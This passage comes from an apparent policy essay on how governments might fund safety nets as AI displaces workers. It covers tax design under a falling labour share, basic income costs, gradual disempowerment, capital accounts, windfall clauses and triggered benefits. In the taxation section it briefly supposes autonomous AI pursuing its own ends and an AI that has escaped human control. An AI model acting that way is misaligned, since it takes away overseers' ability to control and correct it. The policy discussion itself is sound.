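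This would cover many of the people whom the American system leaves out, including the graduates whom a fall in hiring would hurt first. But Danish policy still depends on moving people into vacancies, and parliament can cut benefits when they become expensive. Unemployment more than doubled after the 2008 financial crisis, and in 2010 the Danish parliament halved the maximum benefit period from four years to two. Like the English Poor Law of 1834, the change reduced support when more people needed it.

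Much of the world has far weaker safety nets, though office workers there could lose their jobs to AI as quickly as those in Denmark. The International Labour Organization estimates that only 52% of the world's population has any social protection, such as a pension or child benefit, and that only about one in six unemployed people receives unemployment benefits. In an emergency, a government can raise payments through a programme it already has, but without one it must first find out who needs help and how to pay them.

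### What money and software cannot fix

New software would solve only part of the problem. Five of the six states that GAO studied had modernised their systems before the pandemic, including Florida, which still had eight-hour phone waits. Across the country, states with modern systems started paying the self-employed 8 days sooner than other states did, and extra weeks of benefits 15 days sooner. These gains matter to someone with rent due, but they are small compared with the worst delays.

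The shortage of trained staff was harder to overcome. In Arizona, the people who decide disputed claims normally train for six to eight weeks. Minnesota's officials calculated that the federal staffing formula would have required about 4,000 staff, which they called impractical. Federal funding to run the programmes also depends on the number of claims, so agencies shrink when unemployment is low. Between 2010 and 2019 this funding fell by 32% after inflation. The government could pay for spare capacity instead, and Ganong and colleagues recommend preparing for mass unemployment much as emergency planners do for hurricanes.

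The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* argues for starting with unemployment insurance, because it already exists in every state and can help workers in any industry. More money could raise its benefits, make them last longer and cover more people.

A reader of the article objected that this works only while there are jobs to apply for. If AI did nearly all work, the government would have to drop the time limit and the job-search requirement. Support would then depend permanently on how someone's last job had ended, and a student who graduated just too late to get a job would receive nothing. Dropping that condition as well would turn unemployment insurance into a universal basic income. Monroe (2026), in *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, likewise argues that sweeping displacement would require other policies.

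Despite the objection, unemployment insurance deserves attention now, since people displaced early in a transition would have other jobs to move into. But it is affordable because most people who claim it soon go back to work, and late in a transition they might not.

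## Would a safety net last if most people no longer lived from wages?

Unemployment insurance depends on wages, as does most other public spending in rich countries. If AI did most of the work, governments would have to raise the money from another source. They would also need a reason to keep spending it on people who no longer worked, which may be the harder problem.

### When revenue falls as need rises

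Governments tax work heavily, partly because wages are easy to tax. They are the largest part of national income, employers can deduct the tax before paying them, and few workers can move abroad to avoid it. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) also explains a theoretical reason by dividing profits into two parts. The normal return is what an investor must earn for an investment to be worth making, and anything above it is rent. Suppose a company would build a data centre for a return of 8% a year and ends up earning 20%. Taxing the extra 12 points would not have stopped it from building, but taxing the first 8 might have. The usual advice is therefore to tax wages and consumption, tax rents wherever governments can identify them, and spare the normal return.

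This works badly once the labour share falls. Suppose a country's output is 100, of which 60 goes to workers and 40 to the owners of capital. The government taxes wages at 30% and profits at 15%, which raises 24, close to US tax revenue of about 25% of GDP. It spends all of this on existing programmes, and as AI spreads it also tries to replace half of workers' total lost wages.

| | Today | Early transition | Late transition |
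|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 110 | 300 |
| Labour share | 60% | 40% | 10% |
| Wages | 60 | 44 | 30 |
| Profits | 40 | 66 | 270 |
| Tax revenue | 24 | 23.1 | 49.5 |
| Existing spending plus half of lost wages | 24 | 32 | 39 |

Early in this transition the country is richer, but revenue has fallen because income has moved from wages to profits, which are taxed at half the rate. The government is short by about 9, more than a quarter of what it needs to spend. With the labour share at 40%, output would have to be 32% higher than today, instead of 10%, to close the gap. Late in the transition, the same tax rates bring in more than enough, although wages have halved.

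Money is therefore tightest before the big gains in output arrive. That period could be long, because productivity often dips while firms reorganise around a new technology, as *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) points out. The figures in the late column also assume, in the government's favour, that the country can still tax the profits and that schools and hospitals cost no more in an economy three times as large.

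Raising the tax on wages would help only for a while. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, the most that a tax on labour can raise, as a share of output, is

*s* / (1 + *εs*),

where *s* is the labour share and *ε* measures how strongly people cut back on work when their take-home pay falls. If *ε* is 0.5, so that a 10% cut in take-home pay reduces work by about 5%, the limit is 46% of output at today's labour share in the example and under 10% at the late one. Once the labour share drops below about 29%, no tax on wages, however high, could raise the 25% of GDP that American governments collect now.

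### What to tax instead

Korinek and Lockwood divide the future into two stages. In the first, machines do most of the work, but people still own the machines and consume most of what they produce. The main tax should then fall on consumption, as value-added tax (VAT) does. A consumption tax of 25% takes a fifth of a household's spending power, whether the money came from wages, dividends or an inheritance. If the rate stays constant, nobody can escape it by changing when they spend, so it does not discourage saving.

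An unexpected increase in the tax also works as a one-off levy on existing wealth, because people must pay it when they spend their savings. This is useful when a few people own most of the capital, but it also hits retired people with modest savings. Rich people spend a smaller share of their income, so a flat consumption tax on its own takes a larger share of poor people's income. To offset this, everyone in the model receives an equal payment from the revenue.

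The two economists roughly estimate that a consumption tax would have to be about 37.5% to replace every existing American tax. Much higher rates would lead people to evade the tax or do more for themselves. Where that limits the tax, the economists accept taxing the normal return on capital to some extent. They also want governments to get better at taxing rents, including those from land, radio spectrum, satellite orbital slots and AI monopolies. This is hard in practice because a huge profit may be a rent or the reward for a gamble that most competitors lost, and the accounts look the same either way.

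Their view of taxes aimed specifically at AI depends on who pays. A token tax is a charge on the small units of text or other output that an AI model generates. Charged on a family's AI tutor, it is simply a consumption tax, and the VAT system could collect it. Charged on a hospital's software for reading scans, it makes treatment more expensive to provide. Taxes on robots or on compute, the hardware that AI runs on, discourage investment in the machines behind the growth. Korinek and Lockwood therefore treat them as a fallback in the first stage, at least as ways of raising revenue. (Taxes meant to slow automation have a different purpose.)

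Growiec and colleagues instead favour taxing capital from the start of full automation, or spreading its ownership. They stress how unequally people own it. On the Gini scale, where 0 means perfect equality and 1 means one person has everything, they cite figures of 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for publicly traded shares. But they deliberately leave out how people decide to save and invest, so they can't account for the harm that Korinek and Lockwood worry about. The two papers mostly address different questions, with Korinek and Lockwood looking for the cheapest way to raise money and Growiec and colleagues examining which taxes would narrow inequality.

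#### When AI absorbs the output too

In the second stage, most of what AI produces goes into building more AI, and people consume so little of it that a consumption tax reaches almost none of the output. This could happen because autonomous systems pursue their own ends. It could also happen with perfectly obedient AI, if its owners are a few people who already have all they want and reinvest the rest.

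AI capital is then the only thing left to tax. Korinek and Lockwood compare choosing the tax rate to harvesting, because taking more now leaves less to grow. In the simplest version of their model, the best rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, around 4% a year. Suppose every 100 of capital becomes 120 in a year, after its owners' spending. A 4% tax on the 120 raises 4.8 and leaves 15% more capital than the year before. If people care more about smoothing their consumption over time, the best rate in the same example is about 11%, which raises nearly 13 in the first year but lets the capital grow by only about 7%.

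Matthew Weinzierl of Harvard Business School replied to an earlier draft of Korinek and Lockwood's paper in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (2025). He doubts that taxation would mean much if AI had escaped human control, since it is unclear why the AI would pay. If people are still in charge, he is less worried than Korinek and Lockwood about taxing capital, because most countries already tax dividends, capital gains and corporate profits, and some lost investment would matter little in a world of abundance. He also thinks such taxes help persuade the public that the system is legitimate, a benefit that standard tax theory ignores. Korinek and Lockwood take up part of this argument in their final version and accept that existing tax systems may be fairly well placed to adapt.

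### What a basic income would cost

The cost of a universal basic income is easy to calculate because everyone gets the same amount. The United States has roughly 340 million people and output of about $90,000 per person. Paying everyone $1,000 a month would cost $4.1 trillion a year, and $2,000 a month would cost $8.2 trillion. The table shows these costs as shares of GDP, along with the extra consumption tax that would cover them if people kept consuming two-thirds of output.

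| Monthly payment | Cost today | Extra consumption tax today | Cost after output triples | Extra consumption tax after output triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 13% of GDP | 20% | 4.4% of GDP | 7% |
| $2,000 | 27% of GDP | 40% | 8.9% of GDP | 13% |

At today's output, the higher payment would cost more than all American taxes now raise. The net burden would be smaller, because most people would pay back part or all of the money. With the 20% tax, someone who spends the average of $60,000 a year pays $12,000 and receives $12,000, so the scheme only moves money from people who spend more than average to people who spend less. Savings on existing benefits and smaller payments for children would reduce the cost further. Even so, a 20% or 40% tax on top of existing ones would be politically difficult.

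Growth makes the same payments much easier to afford. In the late column of the earlier example, existing tax rates would leave 25.5 after existing spending, and $2,000 a month would cost 26.7 on the same scale, so the country could almost afford it without raising taxes. In the early column, nothing would be left over. How long it takes to get from one to the other depends on the growth rate. Output per person takes about 55 years to triple at 2% a year, but less than seven at the 18% in Korinek and Suh's simulations.

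However, these savings appear only if the payment stays fixed while everyone else gets richer. A payment of $12,000 a year would fall from 13% of average output per person to 4%. AI might make many goods cheap enough for people to live comfortably on that, but it can't make more land in the places where people want to live. Owners of capital would be bidding for the same houses. If the payment instead rises with output, it permanently costs 13% or 27% of GDP. Growiec and colleagues favour a version of this, in which a tax on capital funds the payment and the amount follows capital income.

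#### Cash or subsidised work?

Weinzierl doubts that a basic income is the right tool. He admits that nobody can know the full effects of a large, permanent one without trying it, but his intuition is that it would do little to help societies cope with the end of work in a healthy way. He also suggests that Korinek and Lockwood rely on it because their model contains no other means of redistribution. His alternative is a large negative tax on earnings, meaning that the government would top up people's pay. The work could include tasks that mean a lot to people but earn little today, or new jobs that public investment creates in fields such as space.

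A wage subsidy addresses the second standard for a safe transition, that people find a place in the economy. Cash alone cannot meet that standard. But the subsidy becomes more expensive as the market value of human work falls, until the government is in effect paying people to turn up. If employers would pay $2 an hour for a task and the government wants workers to receive $15, a full-time job needs a subsidy of about $26,000 a year, more than the higher basic income.

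That may still be worthwhile. Korinek and Lockwood cite earlier research by Korinek and Megan Juelfs, which found that tying payments to work makes sense only if work has benefits that people overlook when deciding whether to work. People might underestimate how much work structures their days, for example, or work might make politics more stable for everyone. Otherwise people are better off receiving the same money and choosing freely whether to work. The disagreement is therefore about how large the benefits of work are apart from pay, and economists have little evidence about that from societies where hardly anyone needs to work.

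### Job losses at home, profits abroad

Everything so far assumes that a government can tax the profits from the AI that displaces its workers, but most countries host no leading AI company. If all the additional profit in the earlier example went to foreign firms that pay tax elsewhere, revenue early in the transition would drop to 19.2, a fifth below today's level. Late in the transition it would be 15, against a need of 39. The shortfall, which growth eventually closes when the profits can be taxed, would instead get steadily worse. This is an extreme case, since local businesses that use AI would keep some of the gains. Growiec and colleagues observe that inequality within such a country is the same whether the income goes to foreigners or to an AI that nobody owns.

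Public finances can still suffer under less extreme assumptions. Ieong, Saputra and colleagues, in *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*, simulated an average OECD country under six scenarios. Over ten years, total tax revenue ranged from roughly flat to 15% lower. With fairly modest support for displaced workers included, public finances ended up as much as 28% worse off. The simulation accounts for profits that companies book abroad and for gains that reach consumers as free or cheaper services, which make people better off but give the government nothing to tax. The paper presents these results as a range of possibilities, not a forecast, and an average hides the difference between countries that host AI firms and countries that don't.

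Consumption taxes offer some protection, because a government collects them where the customer lives. A country without AI companies can still tax its own residents when they pay for foreign AI. These taxes work much less well for a country whose economy relied on answering phones or keeping accounts for foreign businesses. The customers who gain from cheaper service live elsewhere, while people at home have less to spend and so pay less consumption tax.

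Such a country would need transfers from abroad, and the precedents are discouraging. After reunification, western Germany sent the east transfers worth about a third of the east's output, but these were made within one country, under one set of benefit laws. The United Nations' target for aid between countries is 0.7% of the donor's national income, and most donors miss it. AI companies could promise in advance to share exceptional profits worldwide (a "windfall clause"), but the promise would be voluntary and recipients could not enforce it. Recipients would depend on foreign companies and on governments they cannot vote for.

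### Would governments still need their citizens?

People in countries that host AI firms can vote, and much of the disagreement about power is over how much influence their votes would have once they no longer work. Jan Kulveit and co-authors, in *Gradual Disempowerment*, and Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, in the 2025 essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, all expect that influence to decline.

*Gradual Disempowerment* begins with the reasons governments treat people well today. States need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and factories, and serve in the army and police. Educated, healthy and reasonably free people do these things better, so a state that looks after them becomes richer and stronger. David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, told the careers advice group 80,000 Hours that "life can only get so bad when you're needed," and gave the example of eighteenth-century Prussia. By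 his account, Prussia began to educate ordinary people because mass armies with muskets needed better-trained soldiers than armies of knights and peasants had. The elite disliked the idea but could not risk falling behind rival states.

AI could remove each of these needs. If taxes on AI companies fund the state, it no longer depends on its citizens' income for revenue. Software can do the work of officials, and drones and robots can do much of the work of soldiers. Spending on schools then stops paying for itself. Drago and Laine think that parents might still want human teachers, but that governments would no longer have a financial reason to employ them.

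Elections and laws could survive all this but matter less and less. Strikes achieve nothing if no one needs the strikers' work. A general planning a coup today must persuade thousands of soldiers, but whoever controls an automated army might not have to persuade anyone. Duvenaud recalls the Canadian truck drivers who occupied the capital with their trucks during the pandemic. Drivers could not protest that way if trucks drove themselves.

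Duvenaud also thinks a basic income could make politics nastier. One person's success at work does not usually make another poorer, but if everybody lived from the same public fund, a larger payment for one group would mean a smaller one for another. People would have plenty of free time to campaign for their share, and a government facing constant unrest might restrict protest. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, saw a tension in the idea that people would lose power and yet be better than ever at causing trouble. Duvenaud replied that the trouble would provoke the crackdown.

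None of these steps has to be fast or planned, and a country could keep making generous payments through most of them. *Gradual Disempowerment* attributes them to competition, which would penalise any company or state that kept people in important roles after machines became better at them.

### Oil states, pensioners and voters

The best available comparison is with rentier states, which are funded by oil or minerals and so depend less on taxing their people. Many are poor, corrupt or both. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has mineral deposits worth an estimated $24 trillion, almost three-quarters of the population lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024.

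The pattern has large exceptions, because resource income lets rulers neglect their people but does not make them do so. Drago and Laine describe research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog comparing Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Each country earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat ruled each country from the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of token taxes, is wrong to claim that most people in rentier states such as Oman and Saudi Arabia live in abject poverty.

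Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threat of revolt, which pushed Gulf rulers to buy support with public services. This explanation is less reassuring than the result, because rulers would have less to fear from an uprising if AI gave them perfect surveillance and an army that never changed sides.

Norway is the more hopeful case. Its oil fund is worth more than $300,000 for each inhabitant, and its democracy is very strong. *The Intelligence Curse* cites a 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after they discovered oil but that those with relatively strong democracies did not. Many of the countries likely to host AI firms would be in the second group. But oil supplies only about 30% of the Norwegian state's revenue. Norwegians still work, pay income tax and serve in the army, so their government still needs them,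 and no democracy has ever tried to function without its citizens' labour.

#### People who already live without working

Pensioners come closer to the situation of people in an automated economy. Most of them will never work again and few could threaten a government by force, yet rich countries spend large sums on them and politicians are wary of proposing cuts. Old people vote in large numbers, which suggests that votes can protect people's income even when they don't work.

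But pensioners have other advantages. They can say that they paid in while they worked. The workers who now support them expect to grow old themselves, and many would otherwise have to look after their own parents. The first generation that AI displaces could also say that they had paid in, but people who had never had a job could not. On the other hand, pensioners are a minority. Late in a transition, most voters would live from transfers, so any party that wanted to win an election would have to promise to continue them.

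That reasoning fails if the recipients lose the vote, as has happened before. In Britain, until 1918, people who had recently received poor relief could be barred from voting, on the view that those who lived on public money should not decide how to spend it. Paupers were too few to prevent this. If most people were recipients, they would be unlikely to vote to disenfranchise themselves, so the danger to democracy is more likely to come from a coup, or from elections that continue but decide little.

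Some constitutions make support harder to withdraw. Germany's constitutional court ruled in 2010 that human dignity entitles everyone to a minimum income they can live on, and told parliament to calculate the amount properly. The US Supreme Court held in 1960 that workers have no property right to their future Social Security pensions, so Congress can change them. A right like the German one would probably outlast many changes of government, but it would not survive a government that ignored the courts, because judges rely on others to carry out their rulings.

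Abundance is another reason for optimism. If output tripled, a payment of $2,000 a month would cost less than 9% of output, and that share would keep shrinking with further growth. The owners of AI would have less and less to gain by taking the payment away. Drago and Laine accept that abundance could ease the pressure on states, but they see no natural limit to greed or to rivalry between countries. Rivalry is the stronger objection, because a government that fears a war may want every available data centre and power station. No one knows how intense that rivalry would be. Wiblin doubted that it would force a British prime minister to cancel people's freedoms, and Duvenaud agreed that the change would probably be a slow weakening and that countries could avoid it if they coordinated early enough.

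#### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues that accounts such as *Gradual Disempowerment* include plenty of feedback that makes matters worse but none that limits the damage. In these accounts, for example, companies use their growing wealth to gain influence, but nobody forms a movement to stop them. Real societies, in his view, notice what is happening to them and fight about it. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that a technology opens a door and people then choose whether to go through it.

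This is a good objection to the idea of a gradual decline that nobody resists, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. The handloom weavers organised and petitioned Parliament for a minimum wage, and got nothing. Jedlička doesn't promise a good outcome either, and expects that fear of advanced AI could cause serious upheaval before the technology arrives. Such conflict might produce strong new protections for citizens, or it might give a frightened government an excuse to suspend the old ones.

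The argument about power is therefore a much better guide to what could go wrong than to how likely it is. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes the breakdown of democratic institutions under highly concentrated AI wealth as a tail risk, meaning an unlikely outcome that deserves attention because it would be so bad. That seems about right for established democracies early in a transition. The risk is greater where institutions are already weak, and it grows everywhere as governments need fewer people to run the economy and the armed forces.

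If bargaining power does come partly from work, people will find it easier to win lasting guarantees while employers and governments still need them. *Position* argues on these grounds that governments should pass a token tax before they lose the incentive to do so. The same reasoning favours giving citizens a stake in AI companies early, through public wealth funds or individual accounts, instead of relying on each new parliament to renew their income. Ownership is not a complete answer, because it too depends on a state willing to enforce it. Duvenaud points out that English aristocrats owned the land and had all the political connections when industrialisation began, and still missed out on most of the new wealth, although they remained comfortable and the weavers did not.

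## What could be built before the disruption, and what stands in the way?

If lasting guarantees are easier to win while employers and governments still need workers, preparation has a deadline, though nobody knows the date. How early a government must start depends on what it wants to build.

| Proposal | When to start | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Capital accounts and public wealth funds | Decades ahead | Investments need time to grow |
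| Promises to share huge profits, and insurance bought on a market | While the winners are unknown | Winners have no reason to sign later, and insurance becomes too expensive |
| Payment systems and trained staff | Two or three years ahead | Agencies need time to build, hire and train |
| Longer benefits and emergency taxes | Any time before the need | An automatic trigger can start them |

### Savings that need decades

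A capital account is an investment account that a government opens and pays into for a citizen. The United States already has a small version. Under a law passed in July 2025, the government puts $1,000 into an account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028, and the money stays in shares until the child grows up.

In its Economic Policy Framework, Anthropic (2026), the company behind the Claude models, proposes making these accounts permanent and extending them to adults. Young people entering work and workers in exposed occupations would come first. Holders could withdraw money to retrain or relocate, and shares in AI companies could provide some of the funding.

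The table shows what a single deposit of $1,000 would be worth after inflation. The higher return matches the 18% growth in Korinek and Suh's simulations and is far above what shareholders have earned over long periods.

| Yearly return | After 3 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1,158 | $4,322 |
| 18% | $1,643 | about $143,000 |

Adding $1,000 at the end of every year would bring the 5% account to about $4,300 after 3 years and $70,800 after 30. Withdrawing 4% of the larger sum each year would provide about $2,800, a useful supplement but much less than a wage.

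An account that paid $12,000 a year at the same withdrawal rate would have to hold $300,000. An initial deposit of about $69,000 would grow to that amount in 30 years at 5%, but reaching it in 3 years would take a deposit of $259,000. Depositing that much for every American would cost nearly three times the country's yearly output. Capital accounts therefore suit a gradual transition, or the later years of an abrupt one. Anthropic accepts that they would not cushion displacement in the near term, and argues for starting them before disruption is visible because they grow slowly.

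A public wealth fund owns investments on behalf of all citizens and can pay them a dividend. It normally grows slowly too, but a government could build one quickly by taking shares in existing companies. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders that would impose a one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and give Americans shares in the companies.

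Even this would not replace many wages at today's share price. Kinder (2026) reports in *It's Time to Build the Breakwater* that the market valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion when it listed its shares in November 2026. Half of that is about $2,200 per American, before any fall in the share price caused by the tax. The stake would become a serious source of income only if the company grew many times larger, which is also when people would need it most.

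### Promises made before anyone knows the winners

Some agreements are possible only while the parties are unsure who will benefit. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) give the example of the United States and China, which could each promise to share the gains if they developed superintelligence first. A guaranteed 20% of the resulting power and resources is worth more to a country than a 20% chance of all of it, because the first portion is worth more than later ones. A country that had already won would have nothing to gain from the deal.

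The Windfall Clause applies this idea to companies. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed it in 2020 as a binding promise by an AI company to give away part of its profits if they became extraordinarily large. A company might, for example, promise 1% of its profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, and 20% of anything above that. World output is roughly $120 trillion, so the company would owe nothing until its yearly profits passed $120 billion. At $2 trillion, it would owe about $171 billion.

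That is more than most companies have ever earned in a year, but it comes to about $21 for each person in the world. A clause meant to support displaced workers in many countries would need much higher rates, which would make companies less willing to sign. The leading AI companies are also becoming less uncertain about which of them will earn the most, though they are still uncertain enough to have some reason to make a deal with one another. Most countries already know that they host none of these companies and have little to offer them in return.

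The economist Robin Hanson has suggested a form of insurance that such countries could buy without relying on anyone's generosity. Someone places a share of a broad investment fund in safekeeping and issues two tickets for it. The holder of the first ticket gets the share if robots take most jobs by a set date, and otherwise the holder of the second gets it. If the share costs $100 and traders think there is a 10% chance that robots will take most jobs by that date, the first ticket should sell for about $10. A buyer could spend $100 on ten of these tickets and receive ten shares if robots did take most jobs in time.

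A ticket that pays out in shares if most jobs are automated has an important advantage over ordinary insurance. An insurer might go bankrupt if most workers claimed at once, but the shares that would pay ticket holders exist from the start. Buyers would have to act early, because the price of a ticket paying $100 in shares would rise with the danger, to around $90 when the chance reached 90%. The price might be higher than the probability alone implies throughout, because shares could be especially valuable in a highly automated economy. The contract would also need a precise definition of "most jobs". Workers with no savings could afford few tickets, so governments or charities would have to buy for them. No large market currently sells such tickets.

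### Laws that can wait for a trigger

A legislature can pass a benefit extension now that starts automatically when conditions worsen, so legislators do not have to forecast the transition correctly. Marinescu (2025), in *Resilient by Design*, uses this approach to plan for two futures. If AI causes only a short rise in unemployment, "AI Adjustment Insurance" would extend benefits and provide retraining and wage insurance. If joblessness becomes widespread and lasting, the emphasis would move to an income guarantee, with less pressure on people to find work.

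The most detailed American proposal is the *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026), which Senator Ron Wyden and three other Democrats released as a draft in October. It would require every state to offer at least 26 weeks of unemployment benefits. The weekly payment would be at least 75% of a worker's weekly pay in their best recent quarter, up to a state maximum no lower than two-thirds of the state's average wage.

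If the average wage in a state were $1,200 a week, the maximum benefit would be $800. A customer service representative who earned $1,000 a week would receive $750. An accountant who earned $1,600 would receive $800, half their old pay. Many states now replace closer to 30% of wages, so both would gain a lot.

Under a new bill, unemployment benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5% (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (Senate Finance Committee, 2026) also describes "transition wages" for displaced workers who retrain and a jobseeker's allowance for people whom ordinary insurance misses, including gig workers. The allowance could matter a lot if AI mainly reduces hiring, since first-time jobseekers cannot claim ordinary benefits.

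A trigger can also raise money. In the House, Greg Casar, Sara Jacobs and Valerie Foushee have proposed a tax on large AI companies that would rise automatically with unemployment. While unemployment is 5% or less, a company would pay 2% of the value of its tokens or 3% of its revenue from AI services, whichever is higher. The money would fund new jobs in construction, infrastructure, and child and elder care. But unemployment caused by an oil shock would raise the tax just as much as unemployment caused by AI.

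Standby laws also need staff and software to carry them out, and many states lacked these during the pandemic. Both have to be in place before a law is triggered.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's framework groups its proposals into tiers by severity of disruption, with unemployment as the main trigger. The company says it calibrated the proposals to AI that exists today or will arrive within about a year. Before any of the tiers, it wants three foundations: better data on AI use and its effects, a small government unit to interpret the data, and modern systems for paying benefits.

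Tier 1 is an economy with about 5% unemployment, in which headline figures look normal but workers change jobs more often. Besides capital accounts, Anthropic proposes wage insurance, grants for training linked to particular employers, and easier entry into licensed occupations. Companies that adopted AI would also get tax credits for moving workers into substantially different roles. Anthropic acknowledges some weaknesses in these proposals. American evidence suggests that wage insurance can pay for itself through lower unemployment benefits and higher tax revenue, but studies in Canada and Germany are less encouraging. The tax credits can keep unproductive firms alive and attract fraud.

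At about 10% unemployment, Tier 2 would extend unemployment insurance automatically and uniformly across states. Hard-hit industries would get targeted help. People who had exhausted their benefits, and new workers who had looked for a job but not found one, would get monthly payments for basic needs. The payments would be higher for those who took jobs in fields with labour shortages, such as health care. Anthropic would also support rules on the pace of displacement at this point.

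Tier 3 begins when unemployment exceeds its historical peaks. Benefits would last longer and gradually converge on the same amount for everyone, because it becomes harder to justify paying people according to a job they lost years ago. The government would spend more on work caring for people and communities. The framework lists possible new taxes and ways to share income, including a universal basic income, but endorses none of them.

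Anthropic warns that help suited to a temporary shock could make a permanent one worse. A tax credit for keeping people employed, for example, strengthens the link between jobs and income, while a society with little paid work might need to loosen it. The company therefore expects some of the earlier measures to be phased out if conditions approach Tier 3. Firms and workers who relied on them would probably resist.

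#### The company's interest

Anthropic would profit from rapid adoption, so it has an interest in policies that make adoption politically acceptable. Public budgets would pay for most of Tiers 1 and 2, while new levies on AI use appear only as candidates in Tier 3. Yet public finances may be tightest early in a transition, before the large gains in output arrive. If capital accounts held AI shares, millions of households would also have a reason to want AI companies to remain profitable.

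However, some of its positions go against the company's interest. It supports compulsory reporting on how AI companies deploy their systems, says the company is ready to pay its "fair share", and accepts that governments might have to restrict displacement. Independent economists also recommend many of the Tier 1 and 2 measures. The company's interest is a better reason to question the order of the proposals, especially how late taxes on AI come, than to dismiss them.

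### Would the unemployment trigger work?

Anthropic chose the unemployment rate because people understand it and governments measure it regularly. But in the recession that began in December 2007, American unemployment took 22 months to reach 10%, in October 2009, and it stayed there for only one month. The 8.5% threshold in the Senate bill would have been met about seven months sooner. Under either threshold, many people would have used up 26 weeks of benefits before the extension started.

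An abrupt transition could have the opposite problem. At the peak of Levy Yeyati's faster path, 8.75% of workers lose their work in a year and at most 2.6% move into new work. If nobody stopped looking for work, unemployment could rise from 5% to 10% in about ten months. Extending an existing benefit might be possible in that time, but Anthropic's payment for basic needs could be a new programme, which the Labor Department has estimated normally takes at least 30 months to launch. In that case, agencies would have to build it during Tier 1, even though it would not pay anyone until Tier 2.

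A more basic problem is that the unemployment rate leaves out people who stop looking for work. If 5 people in a labour force of 100 are unemployed and 8 more lose their jobs, unemployment rises to 13% as long as they all keep looking, well above the Tier 2 threshold. If 4 of the 8 give up, 9 people out of 96 are unemployed. The rate is then 9.4% and the trigger does not fire, although just as many people have lost their jobs. The November 2026 jobs report showed the same effect on a small scale, as unemployment fell even though employers had cut jobs.

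Anthropic also suggests watching labour force participation, underemployment, wages and the labour share, but it gives no thresholds for them. It doesn't give a number for Tier 3 either, and the historical peak could mean the 14.8% unemployment rate of April 2020 or the roughly 25% of the Great Depression.

A trigger based on change would act sooner. The economist Claudia Sahm proposed one that fires when the three-month average unemployment rate is half a percentage point above its low of the previous year. It would have fired early in the 2008 recession, but it can miss a rise of a few tenths of a point a year, and it ignores people who stop looking for work. Adding the share of 25- to 54-year-olds with a job would account for them. In the example, employment falls from 95 people to 87 whether or not those who lost their jobs keep looking. Using this age group also reduces the effect of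 retirement.

Even this would miss harm that appears mainly in pay. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026) reports that experts think changes to job tasks may be a bigger effect of AI than mass unemployment. Nearly all the handloom weavers still had work in 1832, after their earnings had collapsed. A sensible law would therefore use several indicators and start help when any one of them passed its threshold. It would sometimes pay out too early, but with unemployment benefits that usually does less harm than paying too late.

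### Insuring the move to another job

Other proposals rely less on national statistics and insure each worker's own loss. In *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, the Brookings economist Robert Litan (2026) presents his version, transition insurance, as an affordable way to protect workers from disruption caused by AI, and estimates its cost.

*Insuring America's Workers in a New Era of Offshoring* (Brainard, Warren and Litan, 2005) proposed federal wage insurance when white-collar jobs were moving abroad. The aim was to protect people from structural change "of whatever form".

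Suppose wage insurance covers half of any loss in pay for two years. An accountant whose salary falls from $80,000 to $50,000 would receive an extra $15,000 a year. Because the payment depends on having a job, the accountant has a reason to accept a lower-paid one early instead of waiting for an equivalent position that may no longer exist.

A rough calculation shows when such insurance is affordable. If the average claim costs $15,000 in total and 1% of workers claim each year, a premium of $150 per worker covers the payments. If 2.6% claim, the premium is about $390. In an economy that can move at most 2.6% of the workforce into new work each year, claims cannot go higher, even if 8.75% of workers lose their jobs. (These figures illustrate the arithmetic and are not Litan's estimates.)

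The low cost would then be a bad sign, because most displaced workers would receive nothing from the scheme. Wage insurance needs additional support for people who cannot find work, and their number has no similar ceiling. Anthropic's tiers deal with this better than wage insurance alone, since the main support changes as jobs become scarce. Wage insurance is better early on, because it helps a displaced worker straight away, even if national unemployment is only 4%.

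Proposals also differ over which job losses to cover. AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* argues for insurance specifically against displacement by AI, while the Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* argues for protecting people who lose a job "for any reason". The broader approach costs more in ordinary times, but it avoids a requirement of Trade Adjustment Assistance, under which workers had to prove the cause of their layoff.

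### What exists and what is only proposed

Most of the American plans are still proposals. The children's accounts are law, but at $1,000 each they are much too small to support an adult. Wyden's bill is a draft, and Blake judged in October that it was unlikely to pass in a Senate without a Democratic majority. Wyden introduced an earlier version in 2023, also with longer benefits in bad times, according to the Senate Finance Committee. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

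Wyden's package, also a draft, would fund some help for displaced workers with a tax on data centre operators and remove several of the operators' tax breaks. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) reports that many of the bills in Congress focus on training. One would give companies a tax credit for 30% of AI training costs, up to $2,500 per employee a year. The bipartisan AI Workforce PREPARE Act would improve data on AI layoffs and study a rapid retraining programme, which could help a future government decide what to do but would pay nothing to workers now.

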